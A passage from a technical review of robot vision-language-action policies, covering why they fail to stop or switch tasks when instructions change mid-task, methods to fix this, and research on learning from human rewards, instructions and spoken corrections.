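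Adding training examples in which the robot should hold still helped only partly. The researchers retrained one policy with 15% of its instructions replaced by blanks, neutral sentences or random letters, and with holding still as the correct action in those cases. The retrained policy completed no tasks when given such inputs, but the arm stayed in place reliably in only one of three training runs. The arm also still moved when the instruction described something impossible.

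*DeRail* ran a similar test mid-task with OpenVLA-OFT. The team trained the policy on 50 ordinary demonstrations and 100 short recordings in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm received no movement commands for 20 steps. These recordings started from positions spread across the robot's workspace. The policy then began each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, and the team changed the instruction to "remain still" after 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps, for a total of 50 runs.

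| Time after the instruction | Average distance travelled by the gripper | Average distance from where it was told to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps (1 second) | 7.85 cm | 7.07 cm |
| 50 steps | 20.44 cm | 12.68 cm |
| 100 steps (5 seconds) | 41.29 cm | 23.20 cm |

After 100 steps, the gripper was at least 10 cm from the stopping point in every run, so the movement was more than trembling. The test covers only one policy and a small amount of training. It also doesn't compare these runs with runs in which the old instruction stayed in force, so the arm may have slowed down without stopping. Even so, an operator could not rely on this policy to stop when told.

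Stops that bypass the running policy, such as the halt token used by Liu and colleagues, do much better. In *VoiceGuard* (2026), a wheelchair-mounted system, a spoken "stop" halted the arm in all 20 trials, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds.

### Why the old task wins

One explanation is that each recorded demonstration has a single instruction from beginning to end. In every recording where the gripper carries a bowl towards the shelf, the instruction is "put the bowl on the shelf", so the policy can learn the right movements from the images alone.

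Li, Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation learning can't detect this. Consider the states that occur under only one instruction in the training data, and let g(s) be that instruction. Take any policy π and build a second policy that always acts as if the instruction were g(s):

π′(a | s, l) = π(a | s, g(s))

In the training data, l and g(s) are the same in all these states. Both policies therefore predict the same actions and get the same training score, although π′ ignores every new instruction there. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because they repeat the same pairings. The proof shows only that training allows such a policy. To argue that training produces one, the paper relies on the known tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest cue that works. The same ambiguity affects testing. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) points out that success on a task doesn't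 show that a policy followed the instruction if the scene already suggested the task.

Chen and colleagues looked for the shortcut inside a policy. They compared its internal image features from two runs in one scene, each with a different instruction. A simple classifier couldn't distinguish the runs early on, but it could once the gripper had grasped or moved something. From then on, the policy no longer needs the instruction to identify the task, because the image features are enough.

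A second explanation is that what the robot sees outweighs what it is told. In *DeRail*, OpenVLA-OFT was partway to a bowl when its instruction changed to "remain still", but it still lifted the bowl in 20 of 20 trials. When the researchers blanked out everything in the images except the robot and the bowl, it lifted the bowl in 17. When they froze both cameras on their first images, it never lifted the bowl. Seeing the gripper close to the bowl was apparently enough to trigger the grasp.

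The new instruction reaches the network but has little effect on the movement. *DeRail* measured how strongly π0.5 distinguished four instructions early in a reach and again near the object. The part of the network that processes language kept 95% of the difference, while the part that generates actions lost most of it. Wang and colleagues found a similar loss in OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia. As the gripper neared an object, the effect of a new instruction on the predicted movement shrank by a factor of ten to a hundred.

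A third explanation, from Wang and colleagues, is that the demonstrations never show how to begin B from where A has left the arm. They placed the gripper on a demonstrated approach and moved it slightly. Success held up for shifts of up to 3 cm and tilts of up to about 20 degrees, but rotating the gripper about its own axis by 9 degrees in the wrong direction lowered success by 20 percentage points. A robot that has just finished another task is often much further off. The angle between the gripper's direction and the one B requires averaged from 31 to 98 degrees, depending on the task just completed, and switches succeeded less often when the angle was larger (a correlation of −0.80).

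Putting the arm back in a familiar position mostly solves the problem. For switches at step 30, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.1% of attempts from wherever the arm was, and in 95.0% when the researchers placed the gripper where it is in demonstrations of B just before it grasps the object. This shows that the policy could still do B, but not that it had started responding to instructions again. Li, Liu and colleagues' argument implies that a robot in a position typical of B will do B whatever the instruction is.

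### Retraining the policy to switch

ReSteer and SwitchVLA change how the policy is trained, whereas *DeRail*'s action contrast and Causeway adjust a trained policy while it runs. All four address switching rather than stopping, and each requires something in advance.

| Repair | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|
| ReSteer | Demonstrations divided into stages, a way to put the robot into chosen mid-task positions, and further training |
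| SwitchVLA | A label for every moment of every demonstration showing whether the gripper is touching an object, and a policy trained with these labels |
| *DeRail*'s action contrast | A list of the tasks that could interfere, and demonstrations of each |
| Causeway | Access to the network's internal calculations, demonstrations of the new task, and tuning for each model |

ReSteer starts by finding states in which the instruction makes little difference. In each state s, it draws many actions A from the policy under different instructions L and estimates

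I(A; L | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | s, L)

H, the entropy, measures how varied the actions are. The first term covers all instructions together, and the second measures the variety that remains once the instruction is known. If the arm does the same thing whatever the instruction, the terms are equal and I is zero. If two equally likely instructions lead to entirely different actions, I is one bit. Across several policies, the correlation between I and measured steerability was 0.74. A policy with I near zero can't switch successfully, but one with a high I may still respond to the new instruction with the wrong movement.

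ReSteer then creates the missing examples. It divides demonstrations into three stages: before the grasp, transport and placing. It takes a low-scoring state in task A and finds a nearby state at the same stage in a demonstration of task B. It moves the robot in a straight line from the first state to the second, then lets the policy finish task B. It adds the successful runs to the training data, which now contain similar states with different instructions. Finally, the retrained policy attempts switches by itself and trains on the successful ones.

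The generated examples raised steerability on LIBERO-Goal by 8.8 percentage points, and the full method raised it by 10 or 11. If π0.5 started from the 0.403 reported above, the full method brought it to about 0.51, so it still failed nearly half of its switches.

On a real arm in a kitchen scene, the team skipped the last step. The original π0.5 completed 7% of switches. Training on ordinary demonstrations of the four kitchen tasks raised single-task success to 90%, but switching success only to 33%. With ReSteer's data, switching success rose to 73%. The paper's breakdown by individual switch gives different averages (24%, 40% and 84%, respectively), so the ranking of the three policies is clearer than the size of the gain.

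*SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reuses ordinary demonstrations in three ways instead of generating new movements. Let aₜ be the recorded action at time t and K the length of an action chunk.

| Mode | When it applies | What the policy learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | The instruction matches the demonstration | Continue: aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ |
| Rollback | The instruction differs and the gripper is touching an object | Go back: aₜ₋₁, …, aₜ₋ₖ |
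| Advance | The instruction differs and the gripper is touching nothing | Move in a straight line, measured in joint angles, to the new task's average starting pose |

While running, the policy receives the previous and current instructions and its last estimate of whether it is touching something. It predicts contact, mode and the next actions together. If the arm is holding a bowl when the operator asks for a cup, it retraces its path, puts the bowl down, moves to the starting pose for the cup task and begins. Even if the new instruction is "put the bowl on the table", the robot would first return the bowl to where it found it.

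Contact makes switching harder in simulation. SwitchVLA succeeded in 93.5% of switches before the gripper touched anything, 50.9% while it was touching an object and 68.7% after the first task was finished. π0 succeeded in 40.7%, 8.3% and 10.2%, respectively. Success rates for switches during contact ranged from 0% to 100% across the nine task pairs.

SwitchVLA scored 95.1% and 96.5% on two real workstations for switches during contact, while π0 scored zero on both. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted a switch only if the robot first dealt with the old object in the way SwitchVLA prescribes. π0 had never learned to do this.

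The team also tested training the policy on recorded demonstrations of switches. For one pair of tasks, 200 of these demonstrations raised the success rate of a plain version of the policy from 0% to 91.7% on switches during contact, while SwitchVLA reached 100% without them. Ten tasks have 90 ordered pairs, though, so recording switches for all of them at this rate would take 18,000 demonstrations.

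SwitchVLA's contact labels are easier to produce. GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, generated them mainly from wrist-camera images and partly from the gripper's position, and people who checked them found 80.7% correct. But contact is a crude measure of progress. It doesn't distinguish moving a bowl, which the arm can undo by retracing its path, from pouring soup, which it can't.

### Steering a finished policy

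*DeRail*'s repair compares what the policy would do under the new instruction with what it would do under instructions for competing tasks, and exaggerates the difference. At each prediction, the software measures how far the gripper is from demonstrated paths of the other tasks. Any task h whose average distance d_h is below a threshold counts as interfering, and the software asks the policy for an action under that task's instruction too. It then computes

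a_final = a_new + λ · Σ (1/d_h) · (a_new − a_h)

The sum runs over the interfering tasks, and λ sets the overall strength. The gripper's open-or-close command stays as predicted.

Suppose the arm is moving straight ahead to a red block when the operator asks for a blue one to the right. Write each action as (right, ahead). Under the new instruction the policy predicts (0.2, 0.8), which still points mostly at the red block, and under the old one it predicts (0, 1). The difference is (0.2, −0.2). With λ = 0.03 and the gripper 0.05 metres from the demonstrated paths to the red block, the weight is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, so

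a_final = (0.2, 0.8) + 0.6 · (0.2, −0.2) = (0.32, 0.68)

The movement now points 25 degrees to the right instead of 14. In *DeRail*'s successful LIBERO-Goal runs, the average change of direction was also about 10 degrees. The calculation repeats with each new prediction, so small turns can add up. But if the two instructions produce the same action, the difference is zero and the method has no effect.

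The gains varied across tasks and with the timing of the switch. For π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal, success at step 25 rose from 34.4% to 44.4%. In the block-and-button tasks, it rose from 5.8% to 54.6% for switches midway, but only from 0.8% to 14.2% for the latest switches. On a real arm switching between a red and a blue block, π0 went from 22 successes in 80 trials to 52. In a test with π0, each prediction took about 1.5 times as long.

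A simpler version compares the new instruction only with the old one, at a fixed strength, and needs no demonstrations or list of tasks. In one setting, it raised π0 from 6.7% to 35.4%, compared with 45.4% for the full method.

Successful steered runs can also serve as training data. After two rounds of this training, π0.5 handled switches at step 60 in 37.8% of attempts without steering, up from 17.8%. *DeRail*'s own adaptation of ReSteer reached 30.0% with the same number of added examples.

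Causeway takes a different approach and first brings the arm back to a pose from which the policy knows how to do the new task. If the gripper is holding the wrong object, it opens. The software then takes a pose p\* from a demonstration of the new task and computes the direction u from the gripper's present position p to p\*. For a predicted chunk of movements a₁, …, a_H, the score

J = u · (a₁ + … + a_H)

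shows how far the chunk would carry the arm in that direction. Causeway calculates which small change to the network's internal values would increase J the most, adds a change in that direction and lets the policy produce its actions from the altered values. Similar scores correct the gripper's tilt and rotation. When the arm is close to p\*, the software stops interfering, and the policy carries out the new task normally.

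Wang and colleagues tested 71 pairs of LIBERO-Goal tasks that involve different objects. They switched tasks at step 30, at step 60 and after the first task was complete, and ran 5,112 trials per model.

| Policy | New instruction alone | With Causeway |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 26.0% | 61.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.4% | 64.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 9.9% | 47.5% |

With Causeway, more than a third of the switches still failed for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, and more than half failed for GR00T N1.5. On a real arm running π0.5, Causeway raised success from 14.3% to 94.3% when the switch came just before the grasp. That test used seven task pairs, with five trials for each pair at each switch time. Predictions take about two and a half times as long while Causeway is active.

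In the same trials, the team also contrasted the old and new instructions, using almost the same formula as *DeRail*'s simpler version. This raised π0.5 from 29.9% to 35.2% at step 30 but lowered it from 22.9% to 21.1% at step 60. The result fits the limit in the worked example, where exaggerating a difference helps only if some difference remains.

More conventional ways of moving the arm can outperform Causeway. With OpenVLA-OFT, a separate controller that turned the wrist and then followed a hand-designed path to the same pose scored 73.7%, compared with Causeway's 64.5%. A cruder controller scored 47.2%. Causeway's advantage is that nobody has to design the path.

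Li, Liu and colleagues also move the arm to a familiar state, but they do so from outside the network. They choose the state by estimating how quickly the policy could finish the new task from there. In late switches between the two identical bowls, this raised π0.5's score from 1.2% to 93.1%. Returning the arm to its starting pose and beginning again reached 90.0%, but changed the motion much more abruptly.

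## Training with instructions and rewards together

ReSteer and SwitchVLA teach a policy to switch tasks using movements that engineers prepare beforehand. A robot can also learn from the instructions and rewards that a person gives while it practises. Much of the research on combining instructions and rewards predates large robot policies, and its robots did tasks that are simple by today's standards, such as following a pink ball. It remains useful for its findings about the people giving the signals and for the mathematics of combining them.

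### What people do when they can only give rewards

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie's kitchen has flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, and the task has about 10,000 states. The robot learned by Q-learning and automatically received a reward of −1 for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven. Participants could use the mouse to send it a mark between −1 and 1 at any time. They could also attach the mark to an object by clicking on it, but the learning algorithm ignored the object. The instructions described the marks as feedback and said that participants could not tell Sophie what to do.

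Many participants still tried to use rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. For eight participants, fewer than half of the rewards attached to objects concerned the object Sophie had used last. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 participants praised a bowl or tray that was standing empty on the shelf. Leaving it there is not part of baking a cake, so the praise could only mean "use this next". Q-learning can't use a reward that way, so it credited the praise to whatever Sophie had just done, such as turning towards the shelf.

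On average, 69.8% of a participant's marks were positive. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing the task correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or that they may have given up on negative marks because a Q-learning robot shows no immediate reaction to them. Several participants said they thought the robot would learn better from praise.

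Generous praise causes problems when an algorithm maximises total reward. Suppose an operator gives the arm 0.5 for every step towards the shelf, nothing for a step away, and 1 for putting the bowl down, which ends the attempt. One step from the shelf, the arm can finish and collect 1, or it can back away and approach again forever, collecting 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and so on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the second option is worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.37, so the algorithm learns to move back and forth instead of finishing. Giving −0.5 for each step away would remove the incentive, but people who prefer to praise may not do so.

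Participants gave feedback on more of Sophie's actions as training went on, although the team had expected them to tire. In interviews, they said they gave more once they realised it was helping. Q-learning would have benefited more from that feedback at the beginning. Even so, 17 of the 18 participants taught Sophie the task.

In a companion article also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave people a way to guide Sophie separately from rewarding it. This guidance narrowed the set of actions the robot could choose from next. Someone who wanted Sophie to use the bowl could now indicate that without accidentally rewarding the previous action. In a second user study, the robot's learning improved significantly on several measures.

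### Four places where a signal can enter

Advice can enter reinforcement learning at four points, which Najar and Chetouani call reward shaping, value shaping, policy shaping and decision biasing. In the table, R is the task's ordinary reward and H(s, a) is the mark a person would probably give action a in state s. The weight β sets how much the person's marks count, and it shrinks as training goes on.

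| Method | Calculation | What the signal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β · H(s, a) | The reward, and through it the value of earlier actions |
| Value shaping | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β · H(s, a) | The value of the marked action only |
| Policy shaping | π(s, a) ∝ π_R(s, a) · π_F(s, a) | The probability of each action |
| Decision biasing | Carry out the suggested action | Only what the robot tries next |

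The estimate H comes from TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. TAMER learns to predict a person's marks and, when used alone, picks the action with the highest predicted mark. It doesn't add up future marks, so the arm would gain nothing by dithering. When Knox and Stone tried several discount factors for human marks, zero worked best. With a discount factor of zero, each mark is treated as a complete evaluation of one action, as in value shaping.

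With decision biasing, the robot learns only from the consequences of following the advice. Bad advice wastes an attempt but doesn't directly change the robot's value estimates.

The policy-shaping formula in the table comes from Griffith and colleagues (2013). They multiplied the probabilities learned from the task's reward (π_R) by those inferred from human feedback (π_F), then rescaled the results to add up to one. According to Najar and Chetouani, this outperformed reward shaping and two of Knox and Stone's other combinations. The same multiplication works for an instruction. Suppose the learner slightly prefers the shelf and the operator says "table":

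| | Shelf | Table | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's preferences | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Instruction | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Product divided by its total, 0.31 | 0.161 | 0.774 | 0.065 |

If the speech recogniser instead outputs "counter", the instruction becomes (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and the result is (0.208, 0.125, 0.667). The robot then goes to the counter about two-thirds of the time, although the learner had given the counter the lowest probability and the operator had asked for the table. The table is now less likely to be chosen than it was before the operator spoke.

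The harm done by a misheard instruction depends on how much weight the software gives it. A weight of 0.8 assumes that the instruction is right eight times in ten. If the true rate in a noisy kitchen is six in ten, the misheard instruction should be represented as (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), which lowers the counter's share to 0.43. But a correctly heard "table" then gets only 0.56.

A confident learner creates the opposite problem. With preferences of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), a correctly heard "table" still leaves the shelf at 0.92. The formula treats an instruction as evidence about the best action, which suits advice but not commands. Preferences can outweigh any value except zero, so to stop the arm this way, the software would have to assign zero to every action except holding still.

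### Why the same action earns praise early and criticism later

TAMER assumes that an action should get the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for paid online tasks. Each participant trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. Participants learned beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and saw examples of all three. The dog's first two walks matched its label. On the third walk, every dog took the same harmless detour.

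People whose dog had been bad until then gave the first step of that detour an average of 9.8 on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was −18.3 after two "alright" walks and −10.8 after two good ones. Announcing the labels encouraged people to compare, so the effect may be weaker when they have to judge a robot's level themselves.

These marks behave like an advantage (Q − V), which is relative to what the policy usually achieves. Take the earlier bowl at the table's edge, with Q-values of 0.6 for opening the gripper at once and 0.9 for moving inward first, and add a third action, tipping the bowl over, with a Q-value of 0:

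| What the arm nearly always does | V | Advantage of opening the gripper at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tips the bowl over | 0 | +0.6 |
| Opens the gripper at the edge | 0.6 | 0 |
| Moves inward first | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Opening the gripper at the edge is progress for an arm that usually spills and a lapse for one that has learned to move inward. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats each mark f as an estimate of the advantage:

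θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers and α is the step size. The gradient, ∇ ln π(a | s), is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more probable. If the policy is choosing between two actions with equal probability and α is 0.2, a mark of +1 raises the chosen action's probability to about 55%, and −1 lowers it to about 45%. Without a mark, the policy doesn't change, so the operator can stop commenting once the robot does well.

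In ordinary actor-critic learning, a critic computes f. If people's marks match the advantage on average, COACH's policy is also guaranteed to converge to a local optimum (a policy that no small change would improve). But people can't see the policy's probabilities and have to estimate them from what the robot does.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller with buttons for giving feedback of +1, +4 or −1 and for pausing and continuing the training. Because people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, the software applied the feedback to the action six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. For +1 and −1, the weight halved with about every half second further back in time. For +4, it took almost four minutes to halve, so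 one press could reward a whole sequence of actions.

The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. In one, the trainer first taught it to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and pressed +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at this one and at another that combined two skills.

Under TAMER, the robot also lost behavior it had already learned. The trainer taught it to stay still near the ball with many quick rewards, then to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. TAMER had learned from the many quick rewards to predict a large total for staying, so a single reward lowered that prediction below the one for moving. Under COACH, any positive feedback strengthens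 the action. This is an advantage, but the trainer was a member of the research team who knew which training strategies COACH supports, so the test doesn't show how well other people would do with it.

### Learning what a command means

All the methods so far assume that the robot already knows which action an instruction refers to. Sometimes nobody has told it. An operator might point left to mean "use the left hand", or use a gesture of their own. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, built a system called TICS that works out the meaning of such signals while it learns the task. It does the following at each step:

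1. A task model learns which action is best in each state. It raises or lowers an action's score according to the task reward, the person's approval or disapproval, or both.
2. A contingency model counts which signals the person has given in each state and remembers the most frequent one.
3. An instruction model keeps a separate set of action scores for each signal. Whenever the task model changes an action's score in a state, the instruction model makes the same change for the signal linked to that state.
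4. A shaping component compares how sure the two models are, measured by the gap between the probabilities of their two best actions, and follows the surer one.

Suppose a person has pointed left in twenty different states. In one of them, the robot happens to move its left hand and the person nods. The nod raises the score for "move the left hand" both in that state and for the pointing gesture, so the robot is more likely to try that action in the other nineteen states. If the task model's probabilities in one of those states are (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and the gesture's are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the gap between the two highest probabilities is 0.05 for the task model and 0.7 for the gesture, so the robot follows the gesture.

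The robot has less to learn because there are fewer signals than states. The larger version of the team's robot experiment had 864 states and nine actions, or 7,776 scores to learn. With nine gestures, the robot has to link each state to a gesture and learn 81 scores for the gestures, or 945 items in total.

The team compared TICS with learning from approval and disapproval alone in simulation, on an object-sorting task and a maze. The table shows how many steps were enough for the robot to learn the task in 99% of 1,000 training sessions, for different shares of wrong instructions.

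| Task | Feedback alone | No errors | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 503 | 103 | 329 | 568 | 1,011 |
| Maze | 393 | 39 | 49 | 253 | 1,756 |

Instructions usually still helped when up to about 30% of them were wrong. Beyond that, the robot would have learned faster without them. The errors were random, which suits a system that counts signals and uses the most frequent one. If a person consistently confused left and right in the same place, the most frequent signal there would be wrong.

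Correct instructions can also do harm if the robot learns only from the task's reward. Many squares in the maze have two equally good directions. If the teacher signals "north" where the robot has found that east works just as well, the robot may conclude that the signal means east. The maze took about 25,000 steps with no instructions and about 67,000 with correct instructions in half of the squares. Adding the teacher's approval and disapproval solved this, because the teacher then disapproved when the robot went east, which made the signal's meaning clear in a way the task reward couldn't.

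Najar and colleagues also ran 16 sessions on a real two-armed Baxter robot that sorted objects by their pattern. The teacher nodded or shook his head after every action and used nine hand gestures as instructions. Here the robot learned from these signals without any task reward. Adding the gestures cut the average number of steps from 235 to 135 in the smaller version of the task (72 states). In the larger version, it cut the average from 470 to 166 steps and the average session from 67 to 31 minutes. The teacher was the paper's first author, and a screen on the robot showed him which gesture the robot had stored for each state, so he repeated a gesture only when the stored one was wrong. Other people might gesture less consistently.

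TICS relies on a source of right and wrong that the robot can already interpret. The method in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) does not need one. It infers the task and the meaning of the signals together, but the person and the machine must share lists of possible tasks and meanings. The method was meant to let a user start controlling a device without calibrating it first, and it was tested on synthetic and real EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity.

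For example, suppose the bowl belongs either on the shelf or on the table, and the person's brain produces signal X or signal Y after each movement. The arm moves towards the shelf and away from the table, and X follows. Either X means "right" and the task is the shelf, or X means "wrong" and the task is the table. Repeating that kind of movement would never show which is true. But backing away from both places is wrong for either task, so if the arm does that and Y follows, Y must mean "wrong". X therefore means "right", and the bowl goes on the shelf. The robot has to choose informative movements like this deliberately, and Grizou and colleagues found that it plans efficiently only if it takes into account its uncertainty about both the task and the signals. In an open-ended setting, the list of possible tasks is the harder requirement to meet.

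### Teachers who mix instruction and evaluation

People who can give a robot both instructions and rewards tend to use both. Tarakli, Vinanzi and Di Nuovo (2024), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, had 12 participants teach Vector, a toy-sized robot, to fetch a cube on a grid of 25 squares. Participants taught by talking, and a language model in the system, ECLAIR, split each remark into an evaluation, a correction and guidance, any of which could be missing.

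Suppose the robot goes left and the person says, "That was wrong. You needed to go right. Now go up." The evaluation moves the value of "left" towards −1, and the correction moves the value of "right" in the same square towards 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, initial values of 0.2 and 0 become −0.4 and 0.5. The guidance changes no values but makes "up" the next action. The remark therefore uses value shaping twice and decision biasing once. VLAs can now take a spoken correction as an input, but sorting remarks into evaluation, correction and guidance remains useful for deciding what to learn from them.

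Participants using ECLAIR gave evaluations most often, followed closely by guidance, and rarely made corrections. Tarakli and colleagues think the guidance prevented many of the mistakes that people would have had to correct. Participants spoke a lot in the first two of the eight episodes and hardly at all by the end. With TAMER, they pressed buttons at a high rate almost throughout. Tarakli and colleagues report that ECLAIR was over 70% more effective than TAMER across the training sessions. But ECLAIR's users spoke while TAMER's users had two buttons labelled "correct" and "wrong", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of speech from the effect of having more feedback channels.

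In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues studied how the ratio of instructions to evaluations matters. Their learner moved around a grid of 50 coloured squares and had to reach a goal while avoiding forbidden colours. It learned a reward for each colour and planned its route from those rewards. An instruction changed the rewards so that the named action became more probable. An evaluation changed them so that the action the learner had just taken became more probable, or less probable if the mark was negative, by an amount that depended on the mark.

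The learner visited forbidden squares less often when it received more instruction, and more evaluation helped it reach the goal more often. A mixture of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation gave the best compromise, though the exact proportion made only a modest difference. The teachers were programs that chose between the two at random, so this result doesn't show what mixture people should use when they teach.

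One result from Hsiung and colleagues seems to conflict with COACH. Simulated teachers who marked actions relative to the learner's current policy, taking long-term effects into account, produced unreliable learners that either reached the goal but broke the rules or followed the rules but rarely reached the goal. Teachers who judged only the latest action, by a fixed standard, did better. Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch, because the learner interpreted every mark as a judgement of the immediate consequences of its last action. COACH handles relative marks well because its update rule is designed for them. A learning algorithm therefore needs to match the way its teachers mark, but people don't say which way they are marking.

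### Training people, and training current policies

An alternative is to teach people to give the rewards that the algorithm expects. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, had 20 participants assign rewards to movements of a small robot arm. The task was to reach a point, and the ideal reward was

reward = −0.01 · (distance from the target)² − 0.01 · (length of the movement)²

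with both lengths in millimetres. An arm 30 mm from the target that moves 10 mm should get −9 − 1 = −10. It should get −10 whichever way it moves, even directly away from the target. Most people would surely mark that movement down. The algorithm doesn't need them to, because the next state will be further from the target and earn a lower reward anyway. A person who penalises the direction as well is supplying something closer to an advantage, and the algorithm counts the same mistake twice.

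Half of the participants practised with a second slider that showed the ideal reward. Their training improved the robot's learning by 89% on the task they practised and by 70% on another, reaching a line, for which they had received no guidance. Both tasks penalise squared distance and squared movement, so the second result shows transfer between similar tasks. The slider cannot show an ideal reward for tasks with no known reward formula, such as setting down a bowl gently.

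In current VLAs, people don't have to supply such numbers at every step. The policy receives the instruction as an input, and rewards affect it only through training. In *π∗0.6*, people only have to mark whole attempts as successes or failures. The critic, which also receives the instruction, learns from these marks to estimate the advantage of each action, and the policy trains on the actions, each labelled by whether its advantage was high. The critic thus estimates the quantity that people provide in COACH.

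Changing the instruction partway through an attempt complicates this. In the bowl session, the operator marked the attempt a success at the end, but that mark applied only to the table instruction. If the software applied it to the whole attempt, the critic would learn that the arm had also succeeded at "put the bowl on the shelf". The software therefore has to record the instruction at every step and split the attempt where the instruction changed, which leaves the first part without a mark. Some methods treat a stop as a negative reward, which would be a mistake here.

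## Learning from spoken corrections that change the next step

Suppose the arm in the bowl session lowers the bowl too far to the right, above one of the glasses. The operator could take the controls, or could say "move left a bit" and let the policy make the movement. The phrase changes the robot's next step but not its task, which is still to put the bowl on the table. If the software saves the phrase with the camera images from that moment, the robot can learn to choose the same step without being told.

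### Two levels joined by a phrase

Most robots that learn this way have two levels. A high-level policy looks at the scene and picks a short verbal step, such as "pick up the sponge", and a low-level policy turns the step into motion. Since only a phrase passes between the levels, a person can supply it instead. With o for the observation and ℓ for the phrase:

action = π_low(o, ℓ_operator) if the operator has spoken

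action = π_low(o, ℓ_high) otherwise

The low-level policy still makes every movement, so the operator needs no leader arm or handover of control. However, the operator can only get movements that this policy can produce.

The recording of a spoken correction pairs images with a phrase and, unlike that of a takeover, contains no human movement. It can teach the high-level policy when to choose "move left", but not the low-level policy how to move left.

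### YAY Robot

In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) built YAY Robot, a two-armed system of this kind. Its high-level policy takes up to four images per camera, spaced a second apart, and picks a new phrase every four seconds. To intervene, the operator says "stop" into a microphone and then speaks the correction, which goes straight to the low-level policy. The software saves the phrase with the images, including those from the two seconds before the interruption, to allow for human reaction time.

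The low-level policy first had to learn a set of spoken commands. During data collection, people announced each movement aloud and then drove the arms through it. They pressed one pedal for an ordinary step and another for a correction, so that the team could delete the mistake before each correction and keep the recovery. They also watched early versions of the robot work, and whenever they wished they could give it an instruction, such as to adjust its gripper slightly, they added that skill to later recordings. The robot could therefore already follow many of the corrections that people would want to give.

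Training on the logged corrections changes only the high level. It treats the operator's phrase as the right answer for the images and minimises

loss = −ln π_high(ℓ_operator | recent images)

If the high-level policy gives "move left" a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0, and raising the probability to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.5. The team mixed the corrections with the original data and ran two or three rounds of collection and training. This is DAgger with phrases in place of movements, because people supply the right phrase in situations that the robot's own actions led to.

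The robot's three tasks were to pack a pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small plastic bag, to scoop three ingredients into a bag of trail mix, and to wipe twelve gummy bears off a plate. The table gives the success rate at each stage without corrections and the range of gains across the stages.

| | Bag packing | Trail mix | Plate cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrated segments in the original data | 41,517 | 7,008 | 3,236 |
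| Logged correction segments | 2,028 | 292 | 348 |
| Success without corrections | 65%, 20% and 0% for one, two and three items | 55%, 35% and 20% for one, two and three ingredients | 85% for picking up plate and sponge, 60% of gummies removed |
| Gain with an operator correcting live | 25–50 points | 30–45 points | 15–25 points |
| Gain after training, with no operator | 20–45 points | 15–20 points | 15–25 points |

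Shi, Hu and colleagues summarise the improvement as a rise in success rate from 15% to 50% with live corrections and to 45% after training. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so a 15-point gain in a stage's success rate means three more successes.

Before this training, the high-level policy rarely produced corrections, although its data contained them. Afterwards it gave the low-level policy instructions such as "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt at a grasp, or "wiggle" when an object was caught on the bag. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics, which supports the idea that ordinary users could teach a robot this way. The study doesn't show that corrections take less effort than other data for the same improvement, because the team didn't test what the same effort spent on more demonstrations would achieve.

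### Smaller steps and looser remarks

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used lower-level phrases, such as "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right". A single large model predicts the phrase and then, in a second query, the movement. Software labelled each recorded movement automatically, ignoring directions in which the arm had barely moved and naming the rest in order of size, as in "move arm forward and close gripper". This produced more than 2,500 phrases.

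The same phrase can produce different movements. "Move arm forward" made the arm tilt towards the napkins in one task and turn its gripper to avoid a cereal dispenser in another. To correct the robot, the operator presses a key and types a phrase or uses a shortcut. A screen can show the phrase the robot has chosen.

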